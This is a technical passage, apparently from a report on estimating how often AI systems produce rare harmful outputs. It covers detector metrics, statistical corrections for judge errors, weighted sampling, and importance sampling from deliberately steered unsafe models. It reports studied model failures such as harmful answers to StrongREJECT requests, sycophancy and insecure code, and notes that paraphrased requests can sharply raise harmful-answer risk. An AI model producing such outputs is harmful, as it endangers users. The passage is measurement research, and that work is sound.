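Recall at a fixed review budget is the share of all harmful units that reviewers would find if they read the highest-scoring units first and stopped when their time ran out. In the table, the narrow detector is better for a team that can read 2,000 conversations, and the other detector is better for a team that can read 11,000. A single metric that ignored the budget would rank the detectors the same way for both teams. A team can compare two detectors on the same log without knowing how many harmful conversations it contains, because both recall figures are divided by that same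 number.

Calibration is separate from ranking. A detector is well calibrated if its scores are accurate probabilities, so that a fifth of the conversations scoring 0.2 are harmful. Dividing every score by ten would ruin calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore the ROC and precision-recall areas, unchanged. A detector can also be well calibrated but useless, for example if it gives every conversation a score of 0.001 in a log where one in a thousand is harmful.

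Calibration matters when analysts use scores as probabilities, for instance to choose sampling rates or to estimate prevalence by adding up the scores. Like precision, it doesn't carry over to data with a different mix of harmful and harmless units. A detector calibrated on the balanced test set would give flagged conversations a score of about 0.99, although only 8% of the flagged conversations in the log are harmful. Rebalancing the training data can cause the same problem.

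### The dispute over precision-recall area

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that ROC plots can make detectors look better than they are when positives are rare. In one of their simulations, a classifier catches 500 of 1,000 positives at a false positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, it raises 160 false alarms and has a precision of about 75%. With 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 false alarms and precision falls to about 25%. This drop is visible in the precision-recall plot but not in the ROC plot.

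They also retested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules. On a test set from a worm genome, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, the best program depended on the measure. RNAmicro had the highest ROC area, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest precision-recall area, 0.106, but a ROC area of 0.772.

Many researchers have concluded that precision-recall area is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that rule. They show that the two areas differ mainly in how they weight false positives:

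$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathrm{E}[f(t)], \qquad \text{precision-recall area} = 1 - (1-\theta)\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen harmful unit, and $f(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the false positive rate and the flagged share at threshold $t$. The second formula follows from the flagged-share equation because $f(1-\theta)/q$ is the share of flags that are false. Because the formula divides by $q(t)$, the same false positive rate counts 100 times as much when the threshold flags 0.1% of the log as when it flags 10%.

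A second theorem shows that swapping a harmless unit with a harmful one ranked just below it improves the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves the precision-recall area more near the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter, and that rarity alone is no reason to prefer either.

They also show that precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are more common. In their simulations, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Choosing changes to the model by precision-recall area mostly improved its ranking of the first group, and in the more realistic simulation it worsened the ranking of the second. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar rates of positives, and the effect was stronger when the rates differed more. A company that chooses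 a detector this way could protect users less well in languages where harmful conversations are rarer.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers to see how the rule had spread, and found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only works that do not state the rule.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly defend the precision-recall plot for showing how many flags will be wrong, and McDermott and colleagues accept that use. They object to the area under the curve as a general way of choosing between models, but would still use it when false positives are expensive, such as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs. Mishra and colleagues prefer the area partly because harmful replies are rare, an argument McDermott and colleagues reject. Their better reason is that a guardrail with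 low precision would block many safe replies.

When missing a case is dangerous, as in cancer screening, McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC area because doctors are likely to set a low threshold. That advice doesn't transfer well to large logs. Missing a suicidal user is also dangerous, but a threshold with a 10% false positive rate would send about 100,000 conversations to reviewers, and nine tenths of the ROC plot's width covers even higher rates. Precision-recall area has the opposite weakness, since it rewards a better order among the top conversations even if reviewers will read all of them. For a team that knows how many conversations it can review, recall at that number is a better measure than either area.

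### How uncertain recall is with few harmful cases

Suppose a test set contains six harmful conversations and the detector flags all of them, so its measured recall is 100%. If its true recall were $r$, the chance of catching all six would be $r^6$, which falls to 2.5% when $r$ is 54%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a cautious standard method for proportions, therefore runs from 54% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, starts at 61%. The usual textbook formula fails here too, because it gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

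| Harmful units flagged | Measured recall | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 54–100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55–99.7% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82–95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |

The number of harmless units in the test set does not affect these intervals. A developer could test a detector on 100,000 random conversations from the example log and still have only about 100 harmful ones to estimate recall from. Reusing harmful cases that the detector found earlier would take less work, but would leave out the ones it missed.

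Mishra and colleagues had about 249 harmful replies in a test set of 6,998. That was enough to show that Llama Guard, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.885, was better than the other four classifiers. Their areas ranged from 0.646 to 0.706 with overlapping intervals, so the researchers sensibly did not rank those four.

The false positive rate is easier to estimate because harmless units are plentiful. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 harmless conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That may be precise enough to plan the reviewers' workload, but it is far too imprecise to correct a count, because the interval is 13 times as wide as the 0.1% prevalence the analyst is trying to measure.

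### Correcting a count of flags

Solving the flagged-share equation for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which the two researchers of that name published in 1978 for disease screening:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

The numerator subtracts the expected false alarms, and the denominator adjusts for harmful units the detector misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges, along with confidence intervals and a way to allocate human labels that narrows them.

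In the example, subtracting the 1% false positive rate from the flagged share of 1.089% leaves 0.089%, and dividing by 0.89 gives exactly 0.1%. This works only because the example gives the exact error rates. The next table shows the estimates an analyst would get from the same flags with slightly different assumptions.

| Assumed recall | Assumed false positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
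| 90% (correct) | 1.0% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 1.1% | −0.01% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 45% | 1.0% | 0.20% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate doubles the estimate or makes it negative. The analyst would have to assume half the true recall to double the estimate.

When harm is rare, false positives matter more than misses for estimating its rate, because almost every output in the log is harmless and could be wrongly flagged. Misses can at worst reduce the count to zero, while false positives can multiply it many times. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. With a recall of 90%, the measured rate would be 90% too high. They therefore write their judge's instructions to keep false positives as low as possible while maintaining an acceptable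 recall.

Missed cases matter more than false alarms when a team wants to find harmful conversations, and the reverse is true when it wants to count them. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in two minutes, but nobody will help a user whose conversation the detector missed. A team that uses one judge for both purposes may want a low threshold for sending conversations to reviewers and a high one for counting.

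Measuring the false positive rate accurately enough for the correction can take more labels than estimating prevalence directly. To get within 20% of the true prevalence in the example, an analyst would need to label about 1.2 million harmless conversations, which is more than the log contains. Labeling a simple random sample of 96,000 conversations would give the same accuracy.

Correcting a judge's results for its errors can fail when the calibration set, the labels that people check to measure its error rates, is small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits whether titles recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. For a film dataset, the estimate of one of the judge's error rates was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The paper reports the uncorrected rates as its main result. A judge can be wrong about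 many individual cases and still give a fairly accurate overall rate if its false positives and false negatives partly cancel out. In this audit, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%. When the judge matched less than 3.2% of pairs, the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero. This avoids an impossible negative rate, but a reader could mistake the zero for evidence that similar pairs don't occur. With only three errors, the true false positive rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%. The researchers accounted for this by redrawing the papers and the judge's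 error rates 10,000 times and repeating the correction each time.

The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found a recall of about 20% for a judge that checks AI agents handling customer transactions. In one dataset the judge reported no defects, so there was nothing to scale up. Where it did report defects, a reported rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate between 29% and 56%. The paper calls this only an order-of-magnitude illustration because the formula needs recall and the flagged share for the same unit, and the paper measured recall by type of defect and the flagged share by turn of conversation.

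### When a judge's errors differ between kinds of content

The correction assumes that the error rates from the calibration set also apply to the log. Suppose that 5% of the harmless conversations in the example are violent fiction, which the detector wrongly flags 10.5% of the time, and that it wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is then 1%. If the share of fiction rises to 6%, the overall rate becomes 1.1%. An analyst who still uses 1% will estimate the prevalence of harm at 0.21% and report that it has doubled, when only the share of fiction has changed.

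*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the same problem in comparisons between models. It measures a judge's quality by Youden's $J$, which is $r-f$, the denominator of the correction. $J$ is 0 for a judge that is no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The correction divides any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates by $J$, so a weaker judge makes the resulting error larger.

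Fiedler tested two judges on answers by Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The gap was smaller on mathematics questions, with a $J$ of 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong ranking of the two. In his simulations, when the gap in $J$ was large, the correction gave a worse comparison than the judge's raw labels.

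He advises analysts to report $J$ for each model and to check whether it differs between models before sharing a calibration set. For rare harms, the analyst also needs to compare the false positive rate, and the uncertainty about it, with the likely prevalence. The detector in the example has a high $J$ of 0.89, yet a small error in its false positive rate ruins the estimate.

The study by Mishra and colleagues shows how much the corrected prevalence can depend on the calibration labels. Their judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked 3.66% of 41,944 replies as harmful. Two people labelled 1,050 of the replies, and the judge agreed with the first annotator on 95% and with the second on 93%. The published totals imply that the judge flagged 25 of the 889 replies that the first annotator considered harmless, a false positive rate of 2.8%. For the second annotator, the figures are 69 of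 947, or 7.3%. For the whole set, the correction gives a prevalence of about 1% with the first annotator's labels and a negative number with the second's.

Neither estimate is reliable. The judge marked 15.5% of the annotated replies as harmful, over four times its rate in the full set, so the annotated replies were not typical and its false positive rate may be higher on them than in the full set. But the result still shows that a judge can reach 95% agreement even if most of its positive labels are wrong.

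Dobi and colleagues draw the items that people check from the same probability sample that they use to estimate prevalence. The average error rates therefore reflect the content that users actually saw, including the difficult cases in their actual proportion. They note that their system's false positives are usually borderline material, so the false positive rate is likely to change when such material becomes more or less common. They correct for the judge's errors only when those errors become large relative to the measured rate or to the changes they want to detect.

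### Constrained maximum likelihood

The Rogan-Gladen correction first estimates the judge's error rates and then inserts them into a formula as if they were exact. Maximum likelihood instead estimates prevalence, recall and the false positive rate together, by finding the values that make the observed labels most probable. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of units that people labelled $a$ and the judge labelled $b$, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Let $\tilde n_1$ and $\tilde n_0$ be the judge's totals for units that nobody checked. The quantity to maximise is

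$$\begin{aligned}\ell ={}& n_{11}\log(\theta r) + n_{10}\log(\theta(1-r)) + n_{01}\log((1-\theta)f)\\ &+ n_{00}\log((1-\theta)(1-f)) + \tilde n_1\log q + \tilde n_0\log(1-q)\end{aligned}$$

The last two terms contain the flagged share $q$, and this is how the unchecked units help to estimate prevalence.

With few human labels, the best fit may involve implausible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) therefore limit recall and the false positive rate to 75% credible intervals based on the human labels, which narrow as people label more units. A second version groups units by the judge's confidence and fits separate error rates to each group, which helps when the judge is less reliable on some kinds of content.

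The limits reduce random variation but can introduce bias. Shen and colleagues analyze the simpler case in which the analyst fixes recall and the false positive rate at assumed values. They prove that the bias from wrong values does not disappear as the sample grows. They also show that a small error in recall causes $\theta/(1-\theta)$ times as much bias as an equal error in the false positive rate, where $\theta$ is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the error in recall causes 1/999 as much bias.

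They tested the method by estimating how often a small language model misclassified comments in a dataset of toxic comments, and how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe replies in SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The constrained method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best alternatives, and the version with separate groups reduced it by more than 30% when labels were scarcest. Mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels.

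The method would help much less in the example log. Suppose people label 1,000 random conversations and find that the detector wrongly flagged ten harmless ones. The 75% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 1.5%, so the limits still allow a prevalence from zero to about 0.4%. The theory also doesn't cover the method as Shen and colleagues used it, because they used the same labels to set the limits and to make the estimate.

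### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating recall and the false positive rate. The analyst takes the share of the log that the judge flags and subtracts the judge's average error in a random sample of $m$ units that people have also labelled:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat q - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j - y_j)$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the judge's label and $y_j$ is the human label. A random sample of 10,000 conversations from the example log would typically contain about 100 false positives and one missed case. The average error is then about 0.99%, and subtracting it from 1.09% gives 0.1%.

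The estimate is right on average even if the judge's errors differ between kinds of content, because a random sample includes each kind in proportion. But the sample must come from the whole log, because a sample of only flagged conversations would overstate false positives and contain no misses. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. If a team adjusts a judge's prompt until it does well on the labelled conversations, the judge will make smaller errors on those conversations than on the rest of the log.

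For rare harms, the basic method can be less precise than using the human labels alone, although the same guide describes poor predictions as harmless to validity and, at worst, no help to efficiency. In the example, with 10,000 human labels, the basic method has a standard error of about 0.1%, as large as the prevalence, while the human labels alone give 0.03%. This happens because correcting for the detector's many false positives adds more random variation than the detector removes.

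*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a tuning parameter $\lambda$, which controls how much the judge's labels affect the result:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda(\hat q_{\text{log}} - \hat q_{\text{sample}})$$

The estimate starts from $\bar y$, the share that people labeled harmful, and adjusts it if the judge flagged a different share of the sample than of the log. Setting $\lambda$, the weight on this adjustment, to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 is essentially the basic method. The software uses the value with the smallest expected error, about 0.08 in the example. The paper reports that the tuned version is essentially never worse than either extreme.

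Chen, Lu and colleagues compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). They prove that in large samples basic PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that is better than guessing, and that PPI++ and unconstrained maximum likelihood are equally precise and more precise than both. They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human comparisons between pairs of chatbots, treating 10% of them as labelled. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with basic PPI, and 76 to 96 with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Intervals based on the judge's raw labels were narrow, but for some pairs they never contained the true rate.

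Those win rates were all close to 50%, and the lowest prevalence in the simulations was 10%. Chen and colleagues' variance formulas also apply to rarer events. The table uses them to calculate how many human labels an analyst would need to get within 20% of a 0.1% prevalence, with either the detector from the example or one whose false positive rate is 100 times lower. The last row is for the stratified design from the previous section, with Neyman allocation.

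| Method | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no detector | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1,200,000 | 23,000 |
| Basic PPI | 960,000 | 19,000 |
| PPI++ | 89,000 | 18,000 |
| Flagged and unflagged strata | 16,000 | 10,000 |

PPI++ saves about 7% of the labels with the detector from the example and about 80% with the more precise one, so reducing a judge's false positive rate can help far more than choosing a better statistical correction.

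Stratified sampling needs the fewest labels in both cases because it allocates more of them to flagged conversations. For a judge that answers only yes or no, the efficient estimator that Chen and colleagues derive is the same weighted average of flagged and unflagged units as the stratified estimate. But PPI++ starts from a simple random sample, in which only about 1% of the labels go to flagged conversations, while Neyman allocation gives them about 23%. Chen and colleagues sketch an extension that allows unequal chances of labelling, so an analyst can combine a judge's labels with a sample that favours flagged units.

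## Tests of weighted sampling in simulation and in daily use

Pinterest combines a language-model judge with a risk-weighted sample. Its system measures users' posts rather than AI outputs, but the statistical problem is the same as in a log of conversations. Dobi and colleagues have published a simulation and some results from more than a year of daily use. Facebook, now Meta, had earlier released ml_sampler, open-source software from 2017–2020 that also uses model scores to draw probability samples.

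### How Pinterest draws and labels its daily sample

The system starts from the log of views and considers every post that someone saw that day. Post $j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is its number of views and $s_j$ is a risk score from the models that enforce Pinterest's policies. If both exponents are 0, every post has the same chance of selection. Setting $\nu$ to 1 makes the chance proportional to views, and setting $\gamma$ to 1 as well makes it roughly proportional to views times score. Pinterest uses 1 for both. The small constant $\epsilon$ is the floor that keeps low-scoring posts in the draw, and posts without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

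A day's views can cover tens of millions of posts, so the program avoids holding them all in memory. It gives each post a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1, computes $-\log(U_j)/w_j$, where $w_j$ is the post's weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results, up to the day's quota. Posts with larger weights are therefore more likely to be kept. The program also saves the largest result among the kept posts, which analysts can use to approximate each sampled post's chance of selection. Analysts can use the same sample to estimate rates by country, part of the site or age of post, because the system records how each post's views divide among these groups.

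A language model then applies a written policy to each sampled post and returns a label, a reason and a confidence level. Before launching a new metric, the team compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers and with labels from policy experts. After the launch, people continue to check a random part of each day's sample.

In two policy areas, a majority vote of three language models scored 1.8 and 0.6 percentage points lower on F1 than a single trained reviewer. Individual models varied much more. In one area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points below the reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above it. Switching from Claude to Gemini would raise the number of violations found by more than a fifth, even if nothing on the site had changed. Pinterest therefore keeps the model version fixed where it can and retests the judge after every update.

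### What the simulation shows about risk scores

The simulation has 300,000 invented posts, of which 0.5% break the policy. Most have ten views or fewer, and a few have very many. The risk score averages 0.8 for violating posts and 0.2 for the rest. Dobi and colleagues drew 10,000 posts, estimated the share of views that went to violating ones, and repeated this 500 times for each exponent $\gamma$. The table gives the width of the range that contained the middle 95% of the estimates, compared with the width when sampling by views alone. The 5% in the third row is calculated from the simulation's settings.

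| Exponent on the risk score | Violating share of the sample | Interval width | Effective sample size, as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.54 | 43% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.46 | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.57 | 1% |

Weighting by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, a reduction that would otherwise require about 3.4 times as many labels. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. When the score was raised to the fourth power, one in five sampled posts was a violation, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score and wider than with no score.

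Most of this failure comes from a few harmless posts with very low scores. The fourth power makes their chance of selection tiny, so when one enters the sample, it represents a very large number of views. The simulation estimates the total number of views from the sample and divides by it, so a single such post can change the result greatly. An AI company knows how many conversations its log contains and can divide by that number instead. Harmless conversations then add nothing to the estimate, however large their weights.

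If the total had been known, the fourth power would probably have given the narrowest interval, because violating posts in the simulation rarely have low scores. But violations in real logs can have low scores. The Ash user who wrote about self-harm in a private code would have had one. With a high exponent, such a conversation would rarely be drawn but would get a huge weight when it was. So Dobi and colleagues' advice to use the smallest exponent that finds enough violations is still sensible.

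The simulated score is also unusually good. Its settings imply that a violating post outscores a harmless one about 99.5% of the time. Dobi and colleagues tested worse scores on the same posts. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by 27% with a moderately degraded score and by 63% with a severely degraded one. Even in the severe case, the interval was about 12% narrower than with no score. The effective sample size hardly changed, so a team that watched only that number would have missed the loss of precision. The loss was much easier to see in the number of violating posts in the sample, which fell by more than half.

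All the labels in the simulation are correct by construction. Because the lack of bias follows from the mathematics of weighting, the simulation mainly confirms that the method works as designed when the labels are correct.

### Results from daily use

In three policy areas, weighting by score put 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating posts into a sample of the same size as weighting by views alone. That is a large gain for a team that wants examples, but it doesn't show how much more precise the estimates became. In the simulation, the fourth power raised the number of violations 40-fold and still made the interval wider. Comparing the intervals under both methods would show any gain in precision, but Dobi and colleagues give only the ratios of violating posts.

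They also report the smallest change from one week to another that the system can detect 80% of the time, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Policy area | Labels per day | Smallest detectable change in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

These are relative changes, so in area C the system could detect a rise from 1% to 1.05%. The formula behind such figures assumes that errors on different days are independent. Dobi and colleagues call it a best case and check it against past data. More labels would not reduce the daily variation caused by the judge's decisions on borderline posts or by changes in what people post about, which they say is often larger than the variation from sampling.

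Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, but the published figures imply a minimum rate for each area. To detect a 5% change with 10,000 labels a day, the sample in area C must contain at least about 800 violating posts, or 8% of the sample. Dividing by the 10.8-fold enrichment gives a minimum of about 0.8% of views. The same calculation gives at least 0.2% for area A and 0.05% for area B. These minimums are rough because Dobi and colleagues describe the settings only as representative. The minimums suggest that the published results concern violations that make up at least one view in 2,000. Even with an equally useful score, measuring a harm 100 times rarer with the same relative precision would take about 100 times as many labels.

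The judge's absolute error rates are also confidential, and this matters more. Pinterest normally reports the judge's measured rate uncorrected, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction for false positives only when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. If the measured rate is 0.1%, that threshold is 0.01%. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 30,000 harmless posts without finding a single false positive to show that the judge was below it. Outsiders can't tell whether it is, so they don't know how much of the measured rate consists of false positives.

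When the weekly rate moves by more than the detectable change, the system alerts an engineer. The team has the judge relabel the same posts and sends those with the most influence on the estimate to experts. The team is especially suspicious of sudden rises because false positives push the measured rate up. That suspicion is reasonable for a single alarm, but a team that looked for errors only after rises would gradually bias its trend downwards.

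Across policies, the measured rate correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company relying on reports could have seen a quite different trend on the same site.

### Active testing

Pinterest sets each post's chance of selection before anyone labels the day's sample, whereas active testing updates each item's chance as labels come in. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts the tested model's error on each item. The program draws an item with probability proportional to its predicted error, a person labels it, and the program retrains the surrogate before drawing again.

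Because the chances change after every label, each result needs a weight that depends on when the program drew it. Suppose people label $M$ of $N$ items, and the item at draw $m$ had $c$ times the average chance of selection among the items still left. Its weight is

$$1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\times\frac{1-c}{c}$$

If all the remaining items are equally likely to be drawn, $c$ and the weight are both 1, as in a simple random sample. An item with a tenth of the average chance of being drawn gets a weight of about 10 if it is drawn early from a large log.

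Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation this takes by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt instead of retraining it. Their method removes most of the adaptation but keeps the weighting. On four text-classification datasets, it reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many labels. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters worked as a surrogate for one with 70 billion.

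The method did poorly in one case, which Berrada and colleagues traced to wrong labels in the dataset. An item that is easy for the surrogate has a small chance of selection, so if it is selected and its label is wrong, the result is a large error with a large weight. They also devised a way to judge the accuracy of a single run, but its 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time.

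Individual weights distorted estimates more when models wrote longer answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that two versions of the weighted method did no better than random sampling on four question-answering benchmarks. The surrogate's uncertainty was often low on questions where the tested model's was high, and the resulting large weights dominated the estimate.

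They replaced the individual weights with five strata. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the program groups questions by how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum. The program then assigns labels using

$$m_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right)$$

where $N_h$ is the size of stratum $h$ and $p_h$ is the average share of answers that agree with the most common one. This is Neyman allocation with the smaller model's disagreement in place of the unknown variation in errors. Since the square root is never above 0.5, the constant 0.75 keeps the labelling rate in the most uncertain stratum below 1.7 times the rate in the most certain one. The method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling, and with 70 labels it reduced mean squared error by up to 28%.

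The savings may differ for rare harms, because models get exam questions wrong far more often than once in a thousand. Berrada and colleagues' rule for choosing items would give no benefit in the example log, because for a yes-or-no label of harm it amounts to sampling in exact proportion to the probability of harm.

Small pilot samples are another danger. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites severe failures of rules that estimate each group's variation from a sparse pilot and then allocate labels as if those estimates were exact.

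### Resampling the prompts in a log

A log usually contains one answer to each prompt, but language models generate text partly at random. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, the logged answer will almost always be harmless and the prompt will look safe. Running the prompt many times can reveal the risk.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. They compared one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 answers generated at random. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

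| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The values in the last column may be too high, because a language model judged the answers and may have marked some safe ones as harmful. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, a safe request would have a 63% chance of at least one "harmful" verdict in 10,000 answers. False positives affect the risk estimates for individual prompts less, but a rate of 0.01% still matters when the risk is also about 0.01%.

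Hidden risks of this kind do not bias the overall failure rate. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 prompts to two models. When they increased the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 150, the share of unsafe answers went from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen 2.5 7B and stayed at 0.63% for Gemma 3n E4B. The number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma. Testing with only 5 answers per prompt had therefore missed about half of these prompts for Qwen and most of them for Gemma.

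They then used a classifier trained on the first five answers to rank the apparently safe prompts for further testing, based on their wording and meaning. The top tenth contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random choice. Simply choosing prompts similar to ones that had already failed did nearly as well.

### Importance sampling from an unsafe model

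Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 times. Researchers would need 10,000 answers to expect one example. If a deliberately unsafe version of the model gives that answer half the time, they can sample from that version and count each harmful answer as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About half of the answers are harmful, so the average over all answers is about 0.0001, the original model's rate.

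This is importance sampling. With $k$ answers $x_i$ from the unsafe model, the estimate is

$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the answer under the original and unsafe models, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The method is inverse-probability weighting applied to the answers a model might give, instead of the units in a log. As in a log, any harmful answer that the original model can produce must have some chance of appearing in the sample.

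Angell and colleagues made their unsafe models by steering. They compared a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added the average difference to its activity while it generated text. Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but these may be answers the original model would almost never give. They therefore mixed the two models' word probabilities, or used the unsafe model only for the first few words. They chose the combination using a tenth of the requests, then used it for all of them.

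The estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate risks of about one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, which the researchers tested with 20 ordinary but leading questions each.

The researchers could check the method only on requests for which direct sampling had found harm, and they left out requests with no harmful answers in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far below one in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated risk was about five in a trillion, which no practical direct count could confirm.

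Small changes in wording also had large effects on the estimated risk. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more dangerous. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. An estimate that is accurate for one logged prompt may therefore be far off when another user words the same request differently.

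In a later study, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) show how importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates. They compared its estimates with direct counts of insecure code from versions of Qwen3-8B. They made the model unsafe by reversing the effect of its security training on word probabilities, so they did not test steering. On short expressions, though, where the failure takes a single form, importance sampling with Angell and colleagues' selection method was typically within a factor of 1.2 of the direct count.

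On longer functions, importance sampling was sometimes off by orders of magnitude. In one case the direct count gave a failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, and importance sampling gave about a sixtieth of that. None of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the unsafe model's failures. In theory the estimator is still correct on average, because an extremely rare draw with an enormous weight would make up the difference, but a sample of practical size will almost never contain one.

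Reichherzer and colleagues' alternative measures how fast failures become rarer as an unsafe model is made more like the original, then extrapolates to the original. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, but one was an eighth of the count and another five times the count. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) used a similar extrapolation for harmful requests to Qwen 3 4B in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. Their 30-fold saving applies to distinguishing prompts that produced harm at least once in 100,000 answers from prompts that never did, which is easier than estimating the rate. A reader of their post pointed out that extrapolation can miss failures. If the unsafe model mostly uses one insult and the original mostly uses another, making the model less safe won't reveal the original's usual insult.

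Other methods have had less realistic tests. Dorman and colleagues repeatedly cut a text off and generate a new ending, favouring versions closer to the rare property they want to study. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied single-word outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using models with up to four layers. Some estimators estimated a probability of zero for the rarest outputs, and others overestimated it. The best estimator depended on whether the comparison penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

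### Why resampling can't replace a count of logged events

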